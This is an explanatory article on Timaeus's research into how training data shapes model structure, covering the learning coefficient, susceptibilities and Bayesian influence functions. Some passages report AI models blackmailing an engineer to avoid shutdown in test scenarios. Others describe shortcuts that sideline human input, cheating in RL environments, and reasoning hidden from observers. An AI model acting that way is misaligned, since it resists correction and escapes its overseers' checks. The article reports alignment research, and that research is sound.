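# How training data shapes model structure: Timaeus's interpretability research

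## The argument that alignment depends on how data shapes models

Timaeus is an AI safety research organisation that launched in October 2023 to bring ideas from mathematics and the sciences to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems try to do what people want. Most of its work applies singular learning theory (SLT), a mathematical theory of learning that the statistician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades. In 2026 its leaders joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute in founding a larger nonprofit, Resolution.

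The fullest statement of the group's reasoning is *You Are What You Eat*, a position paper from February 2025 (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al.). It argues that alignment requires understanding how patterns in training data become computations inside a model, and how those computations determine what the model does with new inputs. Four of its eight authors worked at Timaeus at the time, and one of the eight, Daniel Murfet, later became its head of research.

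A neural network contains a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to lower the loss, a score of how badly the network predicts its training data. For a language model, the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. The usual procedure is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch. Nobody writes the resulting program, so researchers who want to know what it computes have to work that out after training.

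### From training data to behaviour

Developers align models mostly by choosing what the models train on. In fine-tuning, they take a network that has already learned to predict text and train it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues group these with newer methods such as Constitutional AI and direct preference optimisation, and argue that all of them work by changing the effective data distribution that the model trains on. They use "effective" broadly, since RLHF also changes the objective. Still, developers don't edit the computation that produces the behaviour in any of these methods.

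Data shapes that computation through four linked structures. The authors call this the S4 correspondence, a name from earlier work by Wang and colleagues.

- **Data.** Text is full of regularities. A surname that has followed a first name once in a story will probably follow it again.
- **Loss landscape.** One can picture the loss as a terrain over all possible weight settings, with height standing for loss. Each regularity in the data creates lower ground at the settings that exploit it.
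- **Training process.** SGD moves downhill through this terrain, often in recognisable stages.
- **Model.** The final weights contain computations such as the induction circuit, a group of attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text) that together continue a sequence by copying what followed the same token earlier on.

A developer controls the data and observes the behaviour. Everything between the two is indirect.

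Several results support the link between data and model. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2018 that deep linear networks, a simplified type of network, learn the strongest correlations in their data earliest and most robustly. Small language models develop in a similar order. They first learn which token tends to follow which, then longer fixed sequences, and later induction and the matching of nested brackets. In the position paper, "deep" patterns are those that networks learn readily and stably.

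Training data often don't determine which computation a network learns. This problem is called underspecification, and it arises because many weight settings reach almost the same low loss, and some of them solve the task in different ways. For example, a company might train an assistant to refuse dangerous requests, using a training set in which every dangerous request happens to contain one of fifty alarming words. One network could learn to judge what a request would lead to, while another learns to detect the fifty words. Both could reach the same loss and pass any test drawn from the same pool, but they would behave differently when a user asks for something dangerous in mild language.

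Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that testing alone cannot give assurance about a widely deployed, generally capable system. Testing is still useful, since a tester who thought to try mild language would immediately catch the word-matching network. But the tester has to guess which inputs will distinguish the candidates, and can't know when to stop guessing without some idea of what the candidates compute.

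### How singular learning theory measures simplicity

When several solutions fit the data about equally well, we want to know which one training will find. SLT answers a version of this question for Bayesian learning, which gives every weight setting a probability instead of picking one. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each setting is before seeing any data. After n examples, it multiplies the plausibility of each setting w by exp(−n·L(w)), where L(w) is the average loss of w on those examples. Rescaling the products so that they add up to one gives the posterior, a probability distribution that favours settings that predict the training data well. The posterior probability of a region of settings is proportional to Z, the integral of the products over that region.

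A region can have a large Z because its best setting has a low loss, or because many of its settings are almost as good as the best. The learning coefficient, λ, measures the second property. As ε shrinks, the volume of settings whose loss is within a small margin ε of the best shrinks roughly like ε to the power λ, so a small λ means that many good settings remain even when the margin is tight.

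In classical statistical models, where every weight has its own distinct effect, λ is half the number of weights. Neural networks are "singular", meaning that many settings of the weights compute the same function. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, explains that λ is less than half the number of weights whenever the best settings form a curve or a surface instead of a single point. For example, suppose a toy model predicts with the product of two weights, a and b. If the best product is 6, every pair on the curve ab = 6 is equally good. The data constrain the weights in only one of two directions, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1.

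A large network has many separate solutions, so researchers need a measure that applies to one solution at a time. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau et al., 2023) introduced the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how tightly the data constrain the weights near one solution. A lower LLC goes with a broader basin in the loss landscape and a simpler solution. The LLC is roughly the number of effective parameters, excluding weights, or combinations of weights, that can vary without changing what the network does.

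### When the simpler solution wins

The central formula follows from these definitions by a short, informal argument. After n examples, a setting whose loss exceeds the local best by much more than 1/n has lost nearly all its plausibility, because exp(−n × excess) is then close to zero. The settings that survive fill a volume of about n to the power −λ, and each carries a factor of about exp(−n·L), where L is now the loss of the local best. Multiplying the two, taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives

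−log Z ≈ n·L + λ·log n

Watanabe proved a precise version under technical conditions, with an error that grows only as fast as log log n. The quantity on the left is the region's free energy, and the region with the lowest free energy has most of the posterior probability.

Now take two regions. U surrounds a simple solution with a slightly higher loss, and V surrounds a more complex solution with a lower loss. Subtracting one free energy from the other, and assuming that the small error terms cancel, gives the logarithm of the odds in favour of U:

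log-odds of U over V ≈ (LLC gap)·log n − (loss gap)·n

U therefore has the higher posterior probability as long as

n / log n < LLC gap / loss gap

and V has it afterwards. Since n grows faster than log n, the accurate solution always wins in the end. This is the principle of internal model selection.

As a hypothetical example of the effect's size, a loss gap of 0.01 and an LLC gap of 20 give a ratio of LLC gap to loss gap of 2,000. With natural logarithms, n/log n reaches 2,000 near n = 19,800.

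| Examples (n) | Disadvantage of U from loss (0.01·n) | Disadvantage of V from complexity (20·log n) | Log-odds in favour of U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10 | 138 | +128 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 184 | +84 |
| 19,800 | 198 | 198 | about 0 |
| 50,000 | 500 | 216 | −284 |

At 10,000 examples, the more accurate solution has practically no posterior probability, since log-odds of 84 mean odds of e⁸⁴ to 1 against it. The switch between solutions is also abrupt, with about 1,100 more examples turning odds of about 150 to 1 for the simple solution into 150 to 1 against it. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) calls such jumps phase transitions and gives reasons to expect them throughout singular models.

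If the two solutions have exactly the same loss, the term in n disappears and the simpler one is favoured at every sample size. This case matters most for underspecification, and *Patterning* (2026), a later paper from the same programme, relies on it.

All of this concerns the Bayesian posterior. Whether SGD selects solutions the same way is an open question. However, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) found that small transformers approached a simpler solution before settling on a more complex one.

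### Why a misaligned solution could be the simpler one

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply the calculation with V as the aligned solution and U as a misaligned shortcut. They imagine developers who provide a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, written well enough that aligned behaviour is the unique best fit to the data. Even then, the theory guarantees the aligned solution only once n is large enough.

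They expect trouble before that point because human values are complex. A network that represents all the exceptions, edge cases and moral distinctions in the specification needs many effective parameters. A heuristic that agrees with the specification on most training inputs needs fewer, so the LLC gap is large. The heuristic also seldom errs on the training data, so the loss gap is small. Both mean that the switch takes more training examples. In the example above, a loss gap a hundred times smaller moves it from about 19,800 examples to about 3 million. They add that pruning and quantisation, which companies use to fit models onto phones and other small devices, also give up some accuracy for lower complexity and could make the problem worse.

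A shortcut could also be harmful, because some of the deepest patterns in real-world data are ones that developers would not want a model to act on. The position paper's main example is instrumental convergence, the thesis of Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom that certain sub-goals are useful for almost any final goal and so tend to appear whatever that goal is. Another is Murfet's "Queen's dilemma", in which a superhuman system has learned the pattern that human decisions are comparatively poor, and sidelines human input without ever openly contradicting anyone. The paper also cites findings that safety fine-tuning is easy to undo, as a sign that such training creates shallow structures. If so, a change of circumstances might break a model's alignment but leave its capabilities intact.

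The mathematics establishes that a simpler, less accurate solution can have most of the posterior probability, but not that the misaligned solution is the simpler one. The second claim is plausible, but the paper presents the theory as a proof of concept and does not estimate an LLC or a loss gap for any aligned and misaligned pair. The opposite is also possible, with plain honesty having a lower LLC than an elaborate policy of seeming honest. Because the gaps in LLC and loss are unknown for real models, so is the amount of data at which the posterior would switch from one solution to the other.

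### Reading and writing structure

The paper proposes two lines of research. The first is interpretability, or learning to read, which would give the existing tools for finding structure inside networks a foundation in Bayesian statistics, so that a statement about a circuit implies something about how the model generalises. The second is patterning, or learning to write, in which researchers would learn which patterns they are putting into the data and how these affect the model, and so move gradually from indirect to direct programming of behaviour. Patterning was barely developed in February 2025, and a concrete method followed in January 2026.

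Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that in reinforcement learning, where a model acts, receives rewards and learns from the results, the data depend on what the model does. The model and its training distribution therefore shape each other. This is a problem for the theory, because the free-energy formula assumes independent samples from a fixed source. They call for extending the theory to data that depend on the model. They expected reinforcement learning to play a far larger part in training than it had in RLHF, and AI companies have since scaled it up considerably.

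### Are empirical methods enough?

One of the two opposing views discussed in the paper is that alignment can do without theory. Machine learning reached its present capabilities with almost no understanding of how structure relates to generalisation, and the empirical methods that have worked so far may keep working. The paper responds with the history of steam engines. Practical tinkerers built the early ones, but as engineers raised pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents led the British and French governments to investigate, and safe operation came to require thermodynamics. Nuclear power is the paper's later example. The analogy is fair as far as it goes, but it also shows how long engineers managed without the theory, and it does not show how close AI is to needing one.

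*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, offers a more direct test. The company's Claude models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. To fix this, the researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant behaves well in situations much like the test scenarios. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also reasons about its values reduced it to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data of this kind, about 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%.

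A dataset that looked much less like the test did equally well with 3 million tokens. In this dataset, a user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The model trained on it also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories targeted blackmail. In further experiments, the gains from constitutional documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

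This success came from trial and error, without help from SLT. The same experiments also illustrate underspecification. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on the documents they trained on beforehand. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand why their best methods work, and that this limits their ability to predict the effects in new settings. They also do not believe that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in reinforcement learning environments that reward cheating.

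Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team gave a less optimistic assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less written reasoning for outside observers to check.

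The two accounts are compatible. Some alignment training carries over to very different situations, and researchers find it by trying many variants and measuring the results. This trial and error has been enough to fix a known failure in models whose misbehaviour people can still detect, but it has not given researchers a reliable way to predict which training will carry over, which is the gap the position paper describes. Anthropic's interpretability team now lists anticipating how training will shape alignment among its reasons for doing interpretability.

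### Is understanding possible?

The other opposing view is that the relation between data, structure and generalisation may be too complicated to understand, and that effort would be better spent on policy and on guardrails around deployed models. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues respond with early results from interpretability. Sparse autoencoders, a fairly simple technique for splitting a network's internal activity into separate features, had found rich and readable structure in large language models. Larger models might even be easier to read, if extra capacity lets them converge on simpler, shared representations. They also quote the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who wrote in 1926 about how hopeless it had seemed to learn anything certain about the interior of stars. But they concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

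Later events give that concession more weight. In December 2025 Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to problems with more immediate use. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of a network's mechanisms and much of the work now has a horizon of 6 to 18 months. Both teams, among the best known in the field, still study the insides of models, but complete explanation is no longer their main goal. Timaeus's statistical approach depends less on complete explanation than circuit-by-circuit reverse-engineering does, because researchers can measure how a part of a network responds to a change in the data without first working out what that part computes.

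## How susceptibilities link parts of a model to patterns in data

A susceptibility measures how one part of a trained network would respond if the training data changed slightly. The idea comes from physics, where researchers can learn about how the atoms in a magnet interact, without seeing inside it, by applying a weak magnetic field and measuring how strongly the material magnetises. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025; later published at ICLR 2026) applies this idea to a small language model, using a small change in the mix of training text in place of the magnetic field. The paper calls any chosen subset of the weights a component, and in its experiments each component is one attention head.

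### Taking the measurement

Suppose a researcher wants to know how one head responds to one token (a word or piece of a word) in a particular context. The measurement has four steps:

1. Start from the trained model and hold every weight outside the head at its trained value.
2. Draw many slightly different versions of the head's own weights, all close to the trained ones.
3. For each version, record how far the overall loss has risen above the trained model's, and record the loss on the token minus the overall loss.
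4. Take the negative covariance of the two lists. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises.

The versions in step 2 come from the localised posterior, which gives a setting w near the trained weights w\* a probability density proportional to

exp(−nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w\*‖²)

The first term favours settings with a low loss, and the factor β controls how strongly. The second term penalises distance from the trained weights, and γ sets the size of the penalty.

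Researchers draw samples from this distribution with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step changes the weights by

−(ε/2)·[nβ·(gradient of the loss) + γ·(w − w\*)] + random noise

where ε is the step size and also the variance of the noise. Without the noise, this would be gradient descent with a pull back towards the trained model. The noise keeps the weights moving, and they spend more of their time where the density is higher. Baker and colleagues used ε = 0.001, nβ = 30 and γ = 300, and for single tokens they took 100 draws from each of four separate runs.

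### Why nobody has to retrain the model

The formal definition concerns a change in the data. Let q be the original data distribution and q′ another source, such as computer code from GitHub. Mixing in a fraction h of the new source gives q_h = (1 − h)·q + h·q′. If ⟨φ⟩_h is the posterior average of an observable φ under the mixed data, the susceptibility is

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩_h/dh, evaluated at h = 0

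Anyone who applied this definition directly would need a new posterior for every change in the data. But the derivative equals a covariance:

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

ΔL(w) is the loss of w on the new source minus its loss on the original data. Elliott and Murfet (2026) give a short derivation in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, an introduction to the theory. The fraction h enters the posterior only through the factor exp(−nβ·L_h(w)), where L_h is the loss on the mixed data. Differentiating this factor with respect to h multiplies it by −nβ·ΔL(w), which contributes −nβ·⟨φ·ΔL⟩ to the derivative of ⟨φ⟩. Keeping the total probability equal to one contributes +nβ·⟨φ⟩·⟨ΔL⟩. The sum is −nβ times the covariance of φ and ΔL, and dividing by nβ gives the formula.

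All the averages in the result are taken over the posterior for the original data, so the same samples can be used for any change in the data. To test a thousand more tokens, a researcher only has to compute their losses on weights already sampled. The result describes how the posterior responds to a very small change in the data and does not predict what SGD would do after a large one.

For a single token, ΔL becomes the token's loss minus the overall loss. Averaging the resulting single-token susceptibilities over a source should give the susceptibility to the whole source. Baker and colleagues tested this by measuring whole datasets separately. They used a 10% mixture for those measurements, so the slope between the two sets of values should be 10. They found a slope of 9.8 and a correlation of 0.96.

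What a susceptibility measures depends on the observable φ. For an attention head, φ is the rise in overall loss when only the head's weights vary, so the susceptibility is roughly the rate at which the head's LLC changes with the data. If φ is instead the loss on another example, the same formula gives an influence function.

### What the sign means

The following toy case has three sampled versions of a head.

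| Version of the head | Rise in overall loss | Token loss minus overall loss | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0333 |

The covariance is 0.0333 − 0.2 × 0.2, or about −0.0067, so the susceptibility is about +0.0067. The more a change to the head harms the model overall, the easier this token becomes to predict relative to other tokens. So the head, at its trained values, lowers the token's probability, and Baker and colleagues say that it *suppresses* this continuation. If the token's relative losses were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 instead, the susceptibility would be −0.0067. Damage to the head would then make this token harder to predict relative to others, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. They call this *expression*.

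The actual calculation differs from the toy case in two ways. The token's average relative loss comes from a separate run in which all the model's weights vary, because the definition refers to the posterior over the whole model. Baker and colleagues also interpret the signs of standardised values, from which they have subtracted the head's average over all tokens, so "suppressed" means suppressed compared with the head's usual response. If that average were +0.01, the token in the table would have a standardised value of −0.0033 and would count as expressed.

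Dividing each head's values by their standard deviation also removes an unknown scale factor. Elliott and Murfet explain that this factor comes from the sampling method and differs from head to head. The drawback is that standardised values can't show which head responds most strongly overall.

### Recovering a known circuit

One susceptibility gives little information about a model's structure, but a large table of them can give more. Elliott and Murfet illustrate this with a simulated magnet, a 20 × 20 grid of spins in which a wall separates two of three regions. They computed the covariance of single spins with the total magnetisation of each region. These covariances were enough to recover the layout, since each spin had a covariance of about 25 to 41 with its own region, while spins on either side of the wall had covariances of about 0 to 1 with the region opposite.

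Baker and colleagues built such a table, called a response matrix, for each layer of a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and eight attention heads per layer. The model was trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets and gave each token a row and each head a column.

Earlier work had located the induction circuit in this model, which gave a known answer to compare with. The circuit works in two stages. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. A previous-token head in the first layer (layer 0) copies information about the first "Harry" to the position of "Potter". An induction head in the second layer (layer 1) matches the new "Harry" to that information, attends to "Potter" and raises the probability of "Potter" as the next token. This model has two previous-token heads and two induction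 heads. Baker and colleagues also count a fifth head, which attends to the current token, as part of the circuit.

They analysed the response matrices with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the rows vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on. Each principal component links a pattern across tokens to a pattern across heads.

| Principal component | Variance explained, layer 0 | Variance explained, layer 1 | Interpretation |
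| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | All heads respond alike; word endings differ from word starts and spaces |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | The induction circuit differs from the other heads |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Partly related to matching brackets |

Almost all the variation is therefore shared by every head. Baker and colleagues connect this shared variation with word segmentation, which means working out where words begin and end. The method may also produce some of the uniformity. Each head's value for a token includes the same average, taken from the run in which all weights vary, multiplied by a factor specific to that head. An unusual average therefore shifts the values for all heads in the same direction.

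The second principal component gave positive weights to the five heads of the induction circuit and negative weights to all the others. The circuit tended to express repeated sequences while the other heads suppressed them, and the roles were reversed for word endings. The same separation appeared in all four training runs, which started from different random weights. The component accounts for less than 2% of the variance, but a pattern that all heads share can't distinguish between them, so any separation had to appear in the remaining variance. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because random signs for the eight heads would produce this split, or exactly the reverse, only about once in 128 attempts. *Patterning* later used this component to choose which training tokens to re-weight.

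The evidence for the third principal component is weaker. Earlier experiments had linked three of its five positively weighted heads to closing brackets, but Baker and colleagues say the correspondence is less clear than for induction.

Baker and colleagues also compared susceptibilities with ablation, in which researchers switch off a head and record the change in loss, and found a negligible correlation. They take this as a sign that susceptibilities carry new information, although noisy measurements would also correlate poorly with ablation. The recovery of the induction circuit and the sensitivity of susceptibilities to context are better evidence that the measurements are meaningful. For one head, for example, the token "to" had positive values in ordinary English sentences and negative values inside mathematical typesetting commands.

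### Watching structure form during training

In *Embryology of a Language Model* (August 2025), Wang, Baker and colleagues followed the same measurement through this transformer's training. Each token in context has 16 susceptibilities, one per head, so it corresponds to a point in a 16-dimensional space. Wang and colleagues used UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together, to plot these points in fewer dimensions at four stages of a training run of about 50,000 steps.

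The induction circuit was visible as it formed. At step 9,000, repeated sequences were mixed with other tokens, and by step 17,500 they had moved to one side of the cloud. The share of variance along the second principal component among these tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4% over the same period. This timing agrees with earlier studies that dated the circuit by other methods.

The plots also showed a structure that nobody had reported in this model, a "spacing fin" made up of spaces, line breaks and similar tokens. By step 9,000 a group of these tokens had separated from the main cloud, and it later rejoined the cloud as a protruding fin. Every token in the fin follows other spacing tokens, and those further out follow longer runs of spaces, sometimes hundreds. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has developed a way to count spacing tokens, possibly spread over many heads.

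The graded response fits that conclusion, but the researchers have no mechanistic explanation of how such counting would work. A response that simply grows with the length of a blank stretch could look much the same. They also warn that UMAP distorts large distances, and that the fin is probably prominent partly because the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, produced many separate spaces. The finding is therefore best treated as a lead for closer study of the heads involved.

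### Why similar tokens should cluster

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker et al., January 2026; later presented at ICML 2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model from an openly available family of language models. It also offered a theory of why the points should form groups.

A table of next-token probabilities has a row for every context and a column for every possible next token. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, rewrites this table as a sum of simple patterns, or modes, each of which pairs certain contexts with certain continuations. Gordon and colleagues give a small example in which a sentence has ended and the next token is either a capitalised word or a line break. One context always leads to the capitalised word, another always to the line break, and a third allows both. The decomposition has two modes. The first captures the average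 continuation, and the second captures the contrast between the two options and gives the ambiguous context zero weight.

Because covariance is linear, a token's susceptibilities are a weighted sum of the model's responses to the modes, minus a constant. The weights depend only on the data. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, they have similar weights and therefore similar susceptibilities.

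The reverse does not hold, because tokens the model has never learned to tell apart can also lie close together. Nobody can compute the modes of real text, since that would require the true probability of every continuation. The theory explains why clusters should appear, but it remains a hypothesis that a particular cluster reflects a particular mode.

To look for clusters, Gordon and colleagues took 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 parts of the Pile, 780,000 in all. They connected each token to its nearest neighbours and searched for groups with many connections inside and few leading out, which produced 510 clusters. A language model labelled the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the labels. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, they judged that a single theme described more than 90% of the members.

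The clusters often group tokens by function. Asterisks used for multiplication fall into different clusters from those used to format text. The letters h, u, y, o and w share a cluster when they are variables after a multiplication sign. Opening and closing quotation marks also fall into different clusters.

Gordon and colleagues repeated the analysis, replacing the localised posterior with plain random noise around the trained weights. This produced 288 clusters, which each contained less variety of tokens and no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks. The shape of the loss landscape therefore adds information, although a good deal of clustering appears without it.

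### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct a model's internal activity from a few features at a time. No such features were available for Pythia-14M, so Gordon and colleagues used existing ones from the larger Pythia-70M. They counted a match when a feature was unusually active on the relevant token in at least 80% of a cluster's sampled contexts. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match. Most of the matching features were active on fewer than 5% of tokens from other clusters, so they were fairly specific.

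This comparison shows that two methods with different inputs, one using losses under changed weights and the other using internal activity, often pick out the same patterns in text. It does not show that they have found the same computation, because a cluster made up mostly of one punctuation mark can match a feature that only detects that mark. The comparison also starts from the 510 clusters and looks for matches among roughly 98,000 available features, so it does not measure how many features have a corresponding cluster.

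The unmatched half is equally hard to interpret. Those clusters could be patterns that the autoencoders missed, or the difference could come from comparing two models. Gordon and colleagues note that it could also arise because several features usually fire on the same token, while their method puts each token in only one cluster. They caution against reading too much into the percentage.

Gordon and colleagues also tested whether the clusters persist in larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters. Tokens that clustered together in Pythia-14M stayed much closer together than random groups in every model. But when they searched the larger models for new clusters, they found only 241 to 358. They suggest this may be because sampling becomes harder with more weights, distances become noisier, and larger models respond to more patterns at once. All these models were trained on the Pile,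 so the tests do not show that models trained on other data would share the clusters.

### A prediction checked by retraining

In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) tested whether susceptibilities correctly predict the effect of changing the data, which recognisable clusters alone don't show. They trained a 15-million-parameter transformer to generate 16 × 16 grids of filled and empty sites in which a connected path of filled sites runs from bottom to top. The susceptibilities for sites that had to be filled to complete a path implied that sparser grids would make this rule easier to learn. When they retrained the model on different mixtures of grids, it learned to form paths faster on those weighted towards sparse grids and more slowly on those weighted towards dense ones.

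The predicted direction of the effect was correct, but the prediction did not include its size. The prediction was also about the whole model's loss, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the link between susceptibilities and data than for the attribution of patterns to individual heads.

### Sampling quality and cost

Baker and colleagues say the main limitation is sampling quality. Successive SGLD samples resemble one another, and using several runs only partly solves this. How the settings affect the results is also poorly understood. If the samples are too far from the trained weights, the covariance describes a damaged model, a risk that outside researchers have since examined. Elliott and Murfet cite a proof that the estimates converge to the true susceptibilities as nβ grows and β shrinks, but the experiments used nβ between 3 and 30, and the proof does not establish how accurate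 the estimates are in that range.

Cost is also an obstacle, because every component needs its own sampling run. Baker and colleagues estimate that sampling all 384 attention heads at a single point in training cost about $2,000 for a model with 410 million parameters and about $5,000 for one with 1.4 billion. They see no fundamental barrier to studying models with 10 billion parameters and think a subset of heads may be enough.

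Results for larger models are also harder to check. The result for the small transformer was convincing because researchers already knew where its induction circuit was. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) notes that a pretrained language model has no independently identified mechanism to compare against.

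## Tracing behaviour to training examples and re-weighting the data

When a model behaves unexpectedly, its developers may want to know which training examples were responsible. They could remove an example, train the model again and see whether the behaviour changes, but doing this for millions of examples would take too much compute. Researchers instead estimate the result from a single trained model, which is called training data attribution. They can also use the covariance formula behind susceptibilities for this, if the observable is the loss on another example instead of the loss contributed by an attention head.

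### The classical influence function

Statisticians have had a formula for this since the 1970s. Suppose a developer gives training example i slightly more weight in the loss. The best setting of the model's weights, w\*, then moves a little, and this changes the loss on a query, the input whose behaviour needs explaining. The influence function is the rate of that change:

IF = −(gradient of the query loss)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on example i)

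H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Extra weight on example i pushes the model's parameters in the direction that lowers that example's loss. The inverse Hessian converts this push into a movement, which is larger in directions where the loss curves more gently. The query gradient then converts the movement into a change in the query loss.

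In neural networks, the Hessian usually has no inverse. For example, the earlier toy model predicts with the product of two weights, a and b. If the loss is (ab − 6)², the Hessian at a = 2 and b = 3 has 18 and 8 on its diagonal and 12 in the other two places. Its determinant is 18 × 8 − 12 × 12 = 0, so it has no inverse. This happens because the weights can move along the curve ab = 6 without changing the loss, so the formula can't determine how far a push in that direction would move them. The Hessian's size is also an obstacle, since a model with 3 million weights has a Hessian with 9 trillion entries.

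To make the Hessian invertible, researchers usually add a small constant to its diagonal, a method called damping. To handle its size, they approximate it. The leading approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. This simplification introduces an error that more data can't remove.

### Replacing the Hessian with a covariance

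Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian altogether. Their paper first appeared in September 2025, and they revised it in March 2026 for ICLR 2026. Instead of following a single best setting of the weights, they ask how the average query loss over the localised posterior changes when example i gets more weight. The answer is the Bayesian influence function (BIF):

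BIF = −Cov(loss on example i, loss on the query)

It is one kind of susceptibility, as Hitchcock and colleagues point out, and researchers estimate it the same way, by recording both losses for each SGLD sample.

Suppose three samples give losses of 1, 2 and 3 on a training example and 2, 2.5 and 3 on a query. The average product of the two losses is (2 + 5 + 9)/3, or about 5.33, and the product of their averages is 2 × 2.5 = 5. The covariance is about 0.33, so the BIF is about −0.33. Changes that help the model with the training example also help it with the query, so putting more weight on the example should lower the query loss. (The estimator in the paper divides by the number of samples minus one, which would give −0.5 here but makes almost no difference with thousands of samples.)

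If the posterior near the trained model is roughly Gaussian, the main term of the BIF is the classical influence function with damping, and the penalty on distance from the trained weights acts as the damping constant. The BIF also includes effects of the loss landscape's shape that second derivatives don't capture.

### How well the BIF works

Kreer and colleagues ran four main comparisons, but only two test whether the BIF correctly predicts what happens when the training data change.

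In one of these accuracy tests, they trained an image classifier with about 2 million weights on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and retrained it 100 times on random subsets of the data. For each subset, they added up the influence scores of its examples to predict the losses on 10,000 test images. They measured how well these predictions correlated with the actual losses. The BIF performed about as well as EK-FAC. It did slightly better when they scored few training images and slightly worse, within the margin of error, when they scored many. EK-FAC ran about five times faster.

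The correlations varied widely when the whole experiment was repeated with different random seeds, although the methods agreed with one another within each repeat. Kreer and colleagues say that either the test is unreliable or influence functions in general do not capture the effects of individual examples. There is therefore better evidence that the BIF and EK-FAC agree than that either is accurate.

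Their other accuracy test used a language model, and the BIF did worse. They fine-tuned Pythia-14M on random halves of a set of Wikipedia texts, again 100 times. The BIF scored 0.110 and EK-FAC 0.221. Even GradSim, which multiplies the two gradients and ignores the Hessian, scored 0.198. The standard deviations were between 0.11 and 0.13, so the ranking is uncertain, but 0.110 was the BIF's best result after a wide search over sampling settings. Kreer and colleagues blame the gap on the difficulty of sampling in language models and expect better samplers to close it.

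The third comparison measured only speed. On the largest Pythia models tested, the BIF was about two orders of magnitude faster than EK-FAC at computing the influence of 400 training sequences on 18 queries. Most of the difference came from the approximate Hessian, which EK-FAC must fit before it can score anything. Once fitted, it can be reused for any number of queries, so the BIF's advantage shrinks as queries are added. The BIF also has to compute the loss on every training example for every sample of the weights. Hoogland, who led the project, says the BIF scales better with model size but worse with dataset size. The conference slides for *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* give the current limits as about 50 million tokens and 3 billion parameters.

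Because each sample of the weights gives a loss for every token, one run can link individual tokens, which would be impractical with EK-FAC. In Pythia-2.8B, the strongest links included "She" with the French "elle", "3" with "three", and "objectives" with "goals". These pairs are plausible, but a method that only detected similar meanings would find them too. Nobody retrained the model without one token of a pair to see whether it got worse at predicting the other.

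The BIF and EK-FAC can also give plausible results that conflict. For a photograph of a lemon, the BIF scored training images of oranges as helpful, while EK-FAC scored them as harmful. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both could be right, because oranges may help a model recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell one fruit from another. If so, whether the oranges count as helpful depends on the sampling settings, which control how finely the BIF measures the loss landscape, and there is no established way to choose those settings.

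### From influence scores to changes in the data

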